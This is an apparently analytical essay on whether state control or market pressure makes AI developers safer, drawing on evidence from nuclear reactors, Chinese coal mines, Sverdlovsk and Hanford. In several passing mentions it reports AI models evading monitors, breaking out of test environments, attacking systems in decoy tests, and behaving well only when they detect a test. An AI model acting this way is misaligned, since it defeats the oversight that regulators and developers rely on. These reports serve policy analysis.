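The Chinese Communist Party has an obvious reason to fear machines it can't direct. Thorbecke argues that even officials who dismiss talk of extinction as American fearmongering have little incentive to let autonomous systems threaten the Party's hold on power. This motive does not depend on shareholders or lawsuits, and it could produce stricter control than either. It might also make officials less tolerant of a gradual loss of control than a company that earns money from each additional task it hands to an agent.

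The Party also has reason to fear blame. If an American chatbot causes a disaster, most people will blame the company. In China, people may ask why the government allowed the service, since the CAC cleared it. The government could therefore bear a large share of the harm from an accident in Shanghai. It would bear much less if someone used a downloaded Chinese model to attack hospitals in Brazil, because the victims could do little to the Party. The export ban on malicious-code tools partly addresses such harm, but the first concerns the ministry lists are sensitive systems and China's own security.

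Graylin reports that local officials' superiors assess them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A successful AI company improves the first three. Only social stability gives officials a reason to worry about an accident, and mainly if it causes trouble nearby. Central and local governments are also seeking shares in AI start-ups. A city that owns part of a developer would lose money if its officials delayed the next model, much as a private investor would.

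On the day of the export proposal, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that called for maintaining AI safety and using AI more widely across the economy, the Singapore newspaper Zaobao reported. The two aims need not conflict, but when a test would delay a popular product, an official has to decide which to favour. The government can also relax its rules with little opposition, by granting an export licence or taking a technology off the list, because few independent groups in China could challenge it.

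American officials used similar discretion when they restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June and later lifted the restrictions. The two countries differ more in how easily outsiders can find out why a government reversed a decision and object to it than in whether the government can reverse one.

### Who tells the leaders?

Fear of blame can also lead officials to hide accidents. At a borne share of 0.3, the state project in the earlier example waited because a month's delay cost it $100 million but saved it $150 million. Suppose officials expect to hide two thirds of accidents, and a hidden accident costs them nothing. Their borne share falls to 0.1 and waiting saves only $50 million, so they release the model. Censorship would have made them less careful even though the danger and the penalty for a public accident stayed the same.

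Harsher penalties would not necessarily solve this, because they give officials more reason to lie as well as more reason to be careful. Targets for coal-mine safety raise the same problem.

Authoritarian leaders may not get the truth even when they want it. In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 article in Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that autocrats lack the corrections that elections, open debate and a free press provide. Their subordinates have reason to tell them what they want to hear. The article also warns that machine learning could make this worse, because a system trained on censored or distorted data can repeat a regime's mistakes and make them look objective. The article is about AI as a tool of government, but its point about feedback also applies to accidents at AI developers.

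Suppose an engineer discovers that a model has been evading its monitors. The report has to pass through a manager, a company executive, a city official and a ministry before it reaches the country's leaders. If each of the four passes on bad news 80% of the time, the leaders hear about only 41% of such cases. If a free press also independently uncovered half of all cases, the leaders would hear about 70%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how much a second source of information can add, even when everyone in the chain usually passes on bad news.

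China has some ways around this problem. Asia Society expects threat assessments from the CAC to reach the top quickly, because Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, sits above the agency in the cyberspace system. The TC260 working group on AI safety, set up in March 2026, could improve those assessments by bringing people who can test models closer to people with power. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and his deputies include people from CNCERT and a research institute of the public security ministry. But a short route to the top helps only if developers report the problem, and CAC officials will probably recognise a forbidden political answer more easily than a model that behaves well only when watched.

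Democratic governments also suppress awkward findings. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told the testing centre CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models while the White House implemented a new executive order. Americans learned of the instruction because the Wall Street Journal reported it. A Chinese newspaper would find it much harder to print the story if it discovered that CAICT had received a similar instruction.

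For now, foreigners supply some of the scrutiny that Chinese journalists and campaigners cannot. The UK AI Security Institute reported Kimi K3's break-out, and CrowdStrike traced attacks to DeepSeek's model. Open weights make this easier because researchers anywhere can download a model and test it without asking its developer or the Chinese government. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max, which made it harder for criminals to alter the model, but foreign researchers can now test it only through a service Alibaba controls.

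## What do other dangerous industries show about ownership and safety?

There are too few frontier developers and too few serious AI accidents to show whether companies or governments handle dangerous models more carefully. Power plants, water utilities, reactors and mines offer better data. Inspectors have recorded failures in these industries for years, and in some places public and private owners do the same work under the same rules. Researchers can also separate factors that are often combined under the term "state-backed". A mine may belong to the state, sell into a competitive market or employ a former vice-mayor, and each of these could affect its safety differently.

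### Public and private owners under the same rules

American environmental law applies to both government and private facilities, so researchers can compare the two. Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* used data from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act, and data from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

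The two political scientists accounted for each facility's size, its past violations, the state where it was located, and local poverty and unemployment. Public facilities still broke the rules more often than private ones, and regulators seemed to punish them less.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Approximate absolute difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
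| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | 1 percentage point | Yes |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | 0.02 a year | Yes |
| Monitoring violations in drinking water | 29% more | 0.18 a year | Yes |
| Any sanction after a Clean Air Act breach | 1% less likely | Close to zero | No |
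| A fine after a Clean Air Act breach | 20% less likely | 5 percentage points | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | 3 percentage points | No |

Some of the differences look larger as percentages than they are. In a typical year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking the Clean Air Act, so a 9% increase means one extra offender in every hundred facilities. High-priority breaches, which usually involve failing to meet pollution standards, affected only about 5% of facilities, so one extra offender in every hundred is a 20% increase.

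The result for monitoring violations may be the most relevant to AI. A utility commits one when it takes too few water samples, analyses them badly or reports a problem late. Konisky and Teodoro consider these violations a better sign of how well an owner manages a utility than contaminated water, because a polluted river makes the job harder whoever owns the utility. Critics of AI developers also complain about missed tests and late reports.

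When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that the federal government tracks under the Clean Air Act, public facilities still looked worse than private ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the facilities were too varied to compare well. An earlier study of water systems, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

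Of the 346 public power plants, 302 belonged to local bodies such as cities and counties. A city that owns a power plant answers to voters and has little influence in Washington, whereas a national AI laboratory in an authoritarian state would have no voters to answer to and might have the backing of the country's leader.

Konisky warned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. He said privatisation could reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure, and that governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

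### Why fines work less well on governments

A fine makes an owner careful only if breaking the rules costs more than following them. Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers usually pay more than private ones to follow the rules and less to break them.

A private company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, especially if its rivals have to buy the same equipment. The manager of a city water utility has to persuade politicians to raise water bills or taxes, and residents who object can vote those politicians out.

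A private company that supplies contaminated water pays any fine out of its own money, and may also lose customers or see its share price fall. When a regulator fines a city's utility, the money comes from the residents who drank the water. The regulator can't credibly threaten to close the utility either, because nobody else supplies the city. Konisky and Teodoro's most extreme example is the US Navy, which the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't realistically shut down for polluting.

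Suppose a company and a city utility can each buy a $1 million filter or risk a $2 million fine, and their managers care equally about clean water (the numbers here are invented). Without the filter, the company has a 25% chance of being fined, so it expects to lose $500,000 in fines. It also expects to lose $700,000 in business because customers may hear about the violation. The total is $1.2 million, so it buys the filter. The utility has a 20% chance of being fined and no competitors, so it expects to lose only $400,000 and goes without the filter.

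Public agencies also have allies who can change the law for them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, resisted environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress eventually exempted the dam. A regulator that expects to lose such a fight has less reason to start it. James Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible" (quoted in Konisky and Teodoro).

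This reasoning also applies to state-run AI developers. China's internet regulator can delay a start-up's chatbot, but it would find it much harder to close a laboratory owned by a more powerful ministry. A fine would have little effect on that laboratory if the ministry covered the loss, which would be another case of Kornai's soft budget constraint.

An authoritarian government could avoid part of the problem, because its leaders can spend money on safety without voters' permission and dismiss a manager who refuses. But they would have to want the laboratory to be careful and know when it wasn't. In the American data, regulators could at least find out about many violations at public facilities, even if they did less about them.

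### Reactors that had to compete

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman found that safety improved instead.

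Hausman compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of industry-wide improvements, such as better equipment, and of lasting differences between the two groups of reactors. But it can't rule out that something else changed at the sold reactors around the time of the sale.

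After the sales, those reactors had fewer fires and fewer unplanned power changes that signalled a malfunction. The safety regulator took serious enforcement action against them less often, and their workers received less radiation. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman cautions that the estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare. She also cites work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that the sold reactors generated substantially more electricity. The additional hours of operation could have led to more accidents, which makes the safety improvement more impressive.

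Her explanation is that shutdowns became more expensive for owners. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner makes a large profit on every hour of operation. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earned a hypothetical $30 per megawatt-hour, a three-week shutdown would cost its owner about $15 million before repairs. A regulated utility could charge customers prices based on its costs, so it had less to lose from a shutdown and less reason to prevent one through better maintenance.

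In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) dispute the size of the improvement. They re-examined the evidence on initiating events, the unplanned emergency shutdowns that are a main measure of reactor safety. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods, they found that the effect of the sales was much smaller and less statistically significant. It was consistently insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009.

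Hausman (2019) responded to their points in *Comment*, in the same volume of the journal. The exchange concerns emergency shutdowns, so it doesn't settle whether the other improvements, such as fewer fires, were real. But an effect that depends so much on two years is weak evidence that competition made reactors safer. Half of the sales were complete by 2001, so a strong effect should probably have been visible before 2008. Still, neither side found that competition made the reactors more dangerous, which critics of the sales had feared.

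These sales changed how the reactors' owners earned their money but did not transfer reactors from a government to private hands, so they tested the effect of market exposure rather than state ownership. They are still relevant to state-run AI developers, because a regulated utility that can recover its costs from customers resembles a lab backed by a patient government. The utilities were free of commercial pressure, but their safety record was no better than their competitors'.

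The sales are a poor guide to how competition affects AI developers, because a rival's new reactor does not make an owner's existing one obsolete. Reactor owners earn the most by running the same machine steadily for decades, so the maintenance that prevents accidents also protects their income. AI developers race to release new models, so an extra month of testing may lose them sales even if the tests find nothing wrong.

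Hausman's explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. She thinks competition might not have had the same effect under weaker rules. She considers strict regulation necessary in any case, because a company with limited liability would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that American reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. Reviews also tended to take longer when state governments took part. These are only correlations, but they suggest that longer regulatory reviews may have improved safety, and that outsiders can help to slow the process. In an authoritarian country, fewer outsiders have the power to do this.

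### Politically connected companies in China

The state steers most leading Chinese AI developers. But a company can also influence the state if its connections protect it from the officials who are supposed to enforce the rules.

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) looked for this effect at publicly traded Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as coal, metals, chemicals and construction from 2008 to 2013. A company counted as connected if its chairman, chief executive or one of their deputies had been at least a vice-mayor in the company's home city, or had held a provincial or national post of similar rank. The data included 1,332 deaths.

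On average, connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year for every 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. In a company with 20,000 employees, that would be about five deaths every three years instead of one every two years. After adjusting for industry, province, size and profitability, Fisman and Wang estimated that the death rate at connected companies was two to three times the rate at other companies.

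Fisman and Wang also compared each company with itself over time, as connected executives arrived and left. The death rate was higher while a company had a connected executive, so the gap can't simply be due to connected companies owning more dangerous mines. State ownership doesn't explain the gap either. The state owned larger stakes in connected companies on average, but the results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for this.

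Connections seem to have helped companies avoid inspections. Among companies that gained or lost a connection during the period, the press reported a major safety violation in 4.6% of the years with no deaths and no connected executive, and in none of the years with no deaths and a connected executive, though this difference could be due to chance. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16% with or without a connection. The authorities also fined companies for pollution less often while they had connections.

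The protection was profitable, but it didn't last after an accident. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, shares in connected companies fell by 8% to 9% relative to shares in other companies. Over the following year, the connected companies lost their extra profits and often their connected executives. But in 26 cases where a company lost its connections in the year after a fatal accident, 19 of the executives found other senior positions in business.

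Shares in unconnected companies did not fall significantly after fatal accidents. Investors therefore seem to have cared more about the loss of political protection than about the deaths. This suggests that a stock market listing does little to encourage safety unless the authorities make accidents expensive. The risk of losses for public shareholders may not be enough to make Z.ai or MiniMax careful.

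Fisman and Wang are cautious about cause and effect, because companies choose their executives, and one that expected trouble might hire a former vice-mayor to deal with it. Fisman and Wang doubt this explanation, because investors should then have worried less about accidents at connected companies, and share prices suggest the opposite. Connected companies might also have been better at hiding deaths, but that would mean the true gap was larger. When Fisman and Wang looked only at accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to hide, connected companies had more than three times as many as other companies.

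These findings suggest that a state-steered developer could be less safe than one without special ties to the government, even if both face the same customers. The parallel is loose, because few founders of Chinese AI companies are likely to be former vice-mayors. DeepSeek's protection, if it has any, would come from its national importance and its state investors. An official who wanted to delay its next model would still have to consider who might object.

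### Making promotion depend on safety

China has tried to solve this problem by changing officials' incentives to enforce the rules. Before 2004, promotion for provincial officials depended on economic growth. The central government then began giving each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of deaths in workplace accidents, which the province divided among its cities. In 2005, provinces began adopting a "no safety, no promotion" policy, which denied promotion to safety regulators and other local officials who missed their targets. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provincial authorities had adopted it.

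Fisman and Wang use a simple model to explain why such a policy might affect connected companies most. Inspecting a company harms the regulator by an amount a, which is larger if the company has powerful friends. A fatal accident harms the regulator's career by an amount D. A company that neglects safety has a chance p of a fatal accident in each of two periods, unless an accident in the first has made it careful. Its chance of having an accident at some point is therefore p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p).

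If even a company that is certain to neglect safety would do less expected damage to the regulator's career than an inspection would cost, the regulator never inspects, and the company knows it. Otherwise, the company and the regulator keep each other guessing, and the company neglects safety with probability:

r = a / [p(2 − p)D]

Suppose that p is 10%, so the chance of an accident over both periods is 19%, and that D is 100. Leaving a negligent company alone then has an expected cost of 19 to the regulator. If inspecting an ordinary company costs 5, that company neglects safety 26% of the time. If inspecting a connected company costs 20, the regulator never inspects it, and the company always neglects safety. Now suppose that a new promotion rule doubles D to 200. The expected cost of inaction rises to 38, so inspecting connected companies becomes worthwhile too. Connected companies now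 neglect safety 53% of the time, and ordinary companies 13%.

The data fit this account fairly well. In provinces that introduced the policy during the study, the average death rate fell by 86% at connected companies but by only 30% at others. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because workplace deaths were falling nationwide. But after allowing for such trends, Fisman and Wang found that connections had almost no effect on death rates where promotion depended on safety. Coal-producing provinces were more likely to have the policy, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

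The model also predicted that connected companies would become no more profitable than others and that companies would lose interest in hiring former officials. Neither happened. Fisman and Wang suggest that companies began using their connections to avoid pollution rules instead. Where the policy applied, connected companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to be fined for pollution, although the estimate was less certain when Fisman and Wang compared each company with itself over time. Targets for one danger may therefore lead companies and officials to neglect another.

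Officials may also have responded by hiding deaths. In an interview with the American Economic Association about later research on the death ceilings, Fisman said that anyone who sets such targets should expect inspectors to manipulate the measures as well as make workplaces safer.

Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, concludes that coal mining safety has improved dramatically since 2003, and that the manipulation of official figures almost certainly can't explain all of the improvement. But he attributes part of it to economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's financial health. A profitable mine can afford better equipment, and miners who can find other work may refuse the most dangerous jobs. Government pressure was not the only cause, but this is still the best example of an authoritarian state presiding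 over a large improvement in industrial safety.

Officials also watch their rivals. Shi and Xi, in *Race to Safety*, analysed quarterly coal-mine deaths in Chinese cities and found that the number in a city tended to rise and fall with the numbers in its "political neighbours", cities whose officials answer to the same superiors. The pattern stopped at provincial borders, although coal deposits extend across them, which suggests that officials adjust their effort to match the people they compete with for promotion. This competition can improve safety everywhere, but it can also keep standards low if no official raises them first.

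### The danger of being about to close

The worst safety offenders in Chinese coal mining were mines run by township and village enterprises, which were generally small and private rather than state-owned. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shanxi Coal Mine Blast and the Failure of Safety Governance* calls these mines the industry's weakest link. They typically produced one and a half to three times as much coal as they were designed for, and their owners falsified death tolls whenever they could.

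This looks like the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro found in America, but the government had singled out these mines for closure and planned to reduce their number to 10,000 by 2010. An owner who expects to lose a mine within a few years gains little from ventilation equipment that lasts 20, and has an incentive to dig as fast as possible. Jamestown blames the lack of investment in safety on the threat of closure as well as private ownership. The government also repeatedly tolerated these mines while claiming to abolish them, because it relied on them whenever the state mines could not meet demand.

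Hausman similarly warns that a reactor owner facing imminent closure might skip repairs, because it has no future profits to protect. The threat of a shutdown thus encourages care only if the owner can prevent the shutdown by being careful.

An AI start-up that will close unless its next model succeeds is in a similar position. State support could make it safer by giving it a future worth protecting, but not if the state promised to keep it open whatever the start-up did.

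### How far the lessons apply to AI

Tying promotions to safety targets works best when accidents are frequent enough for luck to even out. In a province with hundreds of workplace deaths a year, an official who enforces the rules will usually have a better record than one who doesn't. An AI catastrophe might be so rare that officials could ignore the danger for their whole careers without it showing in their records.

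Suppose the AI companies in a city have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and stricter inspections would halve it. An official who serves for five years without tightening inspections has a 95.1% chance of leaving office without a catastrophe. Stricter inspections would raise this to 97.5%. If they also delayed a popular product and reduced the city's growth, an ambitious official would probably not order them, even though they would halve the risk.

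Rare accidents are also hard to learn from. Fisman and Wang could detect the effect of political connections because their data contained more than a thousand deaths. If ten careful AI developers each had a 0.5% annual chance of a catastrophe, and ten careless ones each had a 1% chance, the expected number of catastrophes over ten years would be 0.5 for the careful group and 1 for the careless group. Nobody could tell from that record which group was safer, and the technology would have changed a great deal by then.

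Nuclear regulators deal with this problem by counting smaller failures, such as emergency shutdowns, that may precede a disaster. Hausman also assumes that these failures are linked to the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. AI regulators could count how often models break out of test environments or help users with forbidden tasks. OpenAI's decoy tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked systems it was supposed to leave alone, already produce such a count.

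But AI companies could manipulate these counts more easily than mines can hide deaths. A developer could report fewer escapes by running fewer or easier tests. Models that can detect tests might also behave well during them and badly afterwards. A regulator would therefore have to set the tests itself, or reward developers for finding problems as well as for having few.

Companies that sell access to their models are in much the same position as the owners of competing reactors if a regulator can suspend their service. During a forced shutdown, they would lose sales but still have to pay for their chips, so they have a reason to prevent accidents that regulators would notice. Developers that publish open weights have much less reason to do so, because no regulator can switch off published weights.

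Blame would also be harder to assign. When a mine explodes, everyone knows whose mine it was and which officials were supposed to inspect it. If criminals combined a Chinese open-weight model with an American one to attack a bank in Poland, investigators might not discover which models they had used, let alone which safeguard had failed. Chinese and American regulators would then face almost no risk to their careers.

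We also can't infer much about harm to foreigners from evidence on local hazards. A Chinese city's death ceiling covers workers in that city, whose families can complain to its officials. Foreigners harmed by a Chinese model would not count toward any official's target unless Beijing chose to include them. The contest that Shi and Xi describe would not spread abroad by itself either, because it stops at provincial borders and officials in Beijing and Washington have no common superior to compare their records.

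## What happens when a government runs the dangerous project itself?

A secret weapons programme has no customers, and the government that runs it decides who may know about its accidents. The Soviet Union and the United States both ran such programmes for decades. Only the Soviet Union was authoritarian, so comparing the two can help separate the effects of authoritarian rule from those of state control.

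### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. At least 66 people died, and other estimates range from about 105 to a thousand.

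Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. An honest explanation would have caused the government trouble abroad, because an international treaty banned biological weapons. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, write that the United States and Britain stopped developing anthrax weapons in the 1960s, while the Soviet Union continued in secret for at least another 20 years.

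Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and disproved that story in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They worked out where 66 of the patients had probably been during the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind blew in that direction on April 2, the only day that fitted the evidence.

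On April 11, nine days after the leak, doctors confirmed that the disease was anthrax. At least 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill after that day, according to the dates in Meselson and colleagues' case table. Health teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, offered vaccines across the district and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. If the military had told them about the leak at once, they could have given antibiotics to the roughly 7,000 people who lived in the most exposed area, and to workers there, before anyone had symptoms. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* also concludes that local health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known what they were facing.

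The first published report to give the correct time and place appeared in a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt in January 1980. Meselson writes in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that it relied on an anonymous source. When two Soviet physicians presented the official story in the United States in 1988, Meselson and several of his later co-authors still found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

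Local medical officials told Meselson's team that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers had to rely on gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes and a list that the Russian government used to compensate relatives. In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian newspapers quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak.

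### Contamination at the American weapons plants

American weapons plants were also dangerous to the people around them. Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium for nuclear bombs, as did the Soviet plant Mayak, in the Ural Mountains. In Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), the historian Kate Brown says that each plant released about 350 million curies of radioactivity, almost four times as much as the Chernobyl accident. A review in Physics World gives a lower figure of at least 200 million curies each, but neither source suggests that Hanford released much less than Mayak. Curies measure radioactivity rather than harm, which also depends on the substances released and who is exposed to them.

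Both plants often processed fuel before its most radioactive components had decayed, to produce plutonium faster. When Mayak's waste store overfilled in 1949, its managers did not dare to interrupt production and released radioactive liquid into the river Techa, according to Physics World.

The same pressure existed in America long after the first nuclear race. In the 1970s, the Department of Energy considered closing its ageing uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, so it did not pay for improvements and the equipment deteriorated. Production targets then rose in the early 1980s. GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, testified that the plant's managers put production ahead of environmental concerns. Between September and December 1984, Fernald released about 273 pounds of slightly enriched uranium into the air. The managers were not competing for customers, but they were under pressure to meet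 production targets, much as a company can be under pressure to meet a launch date.

Davies and Probst (2001), in *Regulating Government*, judged contamination at former weapons sites to be the worst hazardous waste problem in the United States in risk, scale and cost. The plants were an extreme case of a government having to regulate itself, because the same government set the production targets and was supposed to enforce the environmental laws.

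### How Americans found out

Hanford began operating in 1944, but the public learned little about its radioactive releases until 1986, about 42 years later. Yeltsin's admission came 13 years after the Sverdlovsk leak. The comparison makes the Soviet government look more open than it was, since dozens of sudden deaths are harder to hide than a gradual rise in radiation, and the admission came after the state had collapsed. Still, elections and a free press evidently did not stop American officials from keeping a dangerous secret for decades.

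They did eventually give outsiders a way to uncover it. Journalists in Spokane used the Freedom of Information Act to make the Department of Energy release 19,000 pages about Hanford, and their newspaper's lawyers went to court for some of the most sensitive documents. The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission* describes the newspaper's finding that the plant released nearly a million curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1957. It also quotes a memo in which Admiral James Watkins, a US energy secretary, argued that disclosing nuclear mishaps would mean "the effective curtailment" of weapons production.

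Courts also limited the programme while it was still running. In 1983, the Department of Energy admitted that its Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. The department claimed that the plant was exempt from the main hazardous waste law, and environmental groups sued. According to ELR's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984), a federal court rejected that claim and found that the department had also broken water pollution law by discharging pollutants without a permit.

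The weapons programme still had some legal exemptions. The Department of Justice's *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* advised that the programme need not follow waste rules that would prevent authorised nuclear work or require it to reveal restricted information. States also could not veto a weapons plant. A future law for a government AI project could include similar exemptions, which would matter most when safety conflicted with the project's purpose.

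The Department of Energy estimates that the clean-up could cost between $641 billion and $840 billion and last until 2100, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). The department runs this work at 15 sites, but about 45% of posts at its clean-up office were vacant in May 2026 after several rounds of voluntary resignations (Acharya, *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage*, 2026). GAO also found that the office was missing chances to learn from countries that had saved money or reduced risks. Officials at the office's headquarters said they usually taught other countries rather than learning from them.

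These costs came too late to make the original managers careful. Suppose a manager in 1950 could have prevented $1 billion of clean-up 50 years later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that saving was worth about $230 million in 1950, but it was worth nothing to a manager whose superiors counted only plutonium. The government eventually bore a large share of the harm, while the officials who took the risks bore very little of it.

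State control and secrecy therefore seem to have been enough to make both countries run their plants recklessly. Authoritarian rule mainly made it harder for outsiders to discover the damage and force the government to deal with it. But this comparison covers only two countries, and they were racing each other, so rivalry may explain some of the recklessness that appears to come from state control.

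### What is known about military AI in China

Very little is publicly known about AI models that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), develops for itself. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model into ChatBIT, a military tool designed to help gather and process intelligence. ChatBIT was small and built on a foreign company's model, so it is not evidence that the PLA could build a frontier model of its own. A research paper about the tool is also not evidence that soldiers used it.

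Some Chinese defence experts question how far commanders can trust AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts worried about shortages of good military data and systems that might be unreliable in battle. Those articles are several years old, and they show what experts were willing to publish, not what commanders decided. The PLA would probably not publish a test in which its best model did not follow an order.

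Even without customers, an army has a strong reason to want a reliable model, because one that misidentifies targets could kill its own soldiers. But reliability protects the army more than it protects outsiders. A hacking model that did exactly what its commander wanted could still shut down foreign hospitals. Secrecy would also make it hard for other countries to learn whether the PLA had tested for such dangers.

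For now, the PLA seems more likely to get advanced AI from commercial developers than to build it alone. A company under market pressure would then decide the model's basic safeguards, though military engineers could remove them if the weights were open. The state laboratory would also depend on the market for its models, contrary to the usual picture of it racing ahead of the market.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

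In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let the American military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, and Anthropic challenged the decision to label it a risk in court.

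An elected government had punished a developer, Anthropic, for limits it had set for itself. Anthropic kept the limits, so the direct damage to self-regulation may be smaller than it seems. OpenAI said that its agreement with the Pentagon contained similar protections. But other developers learned that such limits could lose them more than the contract in question. The dispute was about how the military could use a model, and there is no sign that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to do less testing.

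Anthropic found it easier to refuse the Pentagon because it had many other customers and could probably survive without the Pentagon's business. Its independence from the government depended partly on commercial income, which people often blame for making developers careless. A state-run developer has no other customers to fall back on, and its managers would be refusing their own employer.

Competition also made the refusal less effective, because the Pentagon could buy from a rival. A military that wants fewer restrictions needs only one capable supplier to agree. Chinese officials could also choose among Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, and a company there would find it much harder to refuse publicly or sue the defence ministry.

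### Requiring both the company and the government to agree

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) argues that private companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) under government oversight, with investors from around the world. He prefers this to a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about that project, and even Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death.

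Bostrom's model would create what he calls "a kind of dual veto". The company could decide not to build or sell something, and the government could forbid the company from doing so. A dangerous release would therefore require both to agree, whereas a government project would require only the government's agreement.

Suppose the company and the government would each wrongly approve 30% of dangerous releases. If they make their mistakes independently, both will approve only 9%. If the government trusts the company's tests, the figure is still 30%. A second veto also blocks more safe releases. If each wrongly rejects 10% of these, again independently, together they will block 19%.

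The two vetoes might not be very independent in practice. Bostrom expects AI to develop too fast for ordinary regulation, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or government representatives inside the company. This would help officials understand the risks, but people who work together every day may also come to share hopes and blind spots.

The Pentagon dispute shows another weakness. Bostrom acknowledges that if there are several AGI companies, one may refuse to make a harmful product only for a rival to make it. He also considers having a single company, which would avoid this problem and could pause without a competitor overtaking it. But the government would then have more reason to seize that company or force it to cooperate. American law already lets the president make companies prioritize certain government orders.

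Bostrom proposes several ways to protect the company:

- The government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise it or impose punitive taxes on it.
- Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, so they would lose money if the government took over.
- The company would keep some data centres and model weights abroad.
- Several countries would hold digital keys, and the data centres would stop working if too many of them withheld their approval.

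These protections are meant to secure property rather than safety, and the investors who would oppose a seizure might also oppose an expensive pause. The government could still order a pause, but it would have to overcome the influence those investors hold by design. But foreign investors would share the leading company's profits, which Bostrom thinks might slightly reduce their governments' wish to race it.

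Bostrom says any technologically capable country could adopt the model, but the company's veto depends on courts that will defend its property against the government. DeepSeek's founder can outvote the national AI fund, but his votes would be of little use if officials threatened to arrest him. Foreign data centres and digital keys would offer better protection because they don't rely on Chinese courts. A government that fears foreign control would probably not accept them.

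### Building caution into a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how the United States could make such a project safer if it decided to run one. She takes no position on whether it should. Her seven features are:

1. Rules for passing warnings up to the leadership
2. Procedures for pausing the work
3. A board with binding authority
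4. Internal audits and a separate team that estimates risk
5. A division that monitors rival countries and plans for crises
6. Research into ways of checking whether countries obey an AI treaty
7. Limits on the use of AI to speed up the project's own research

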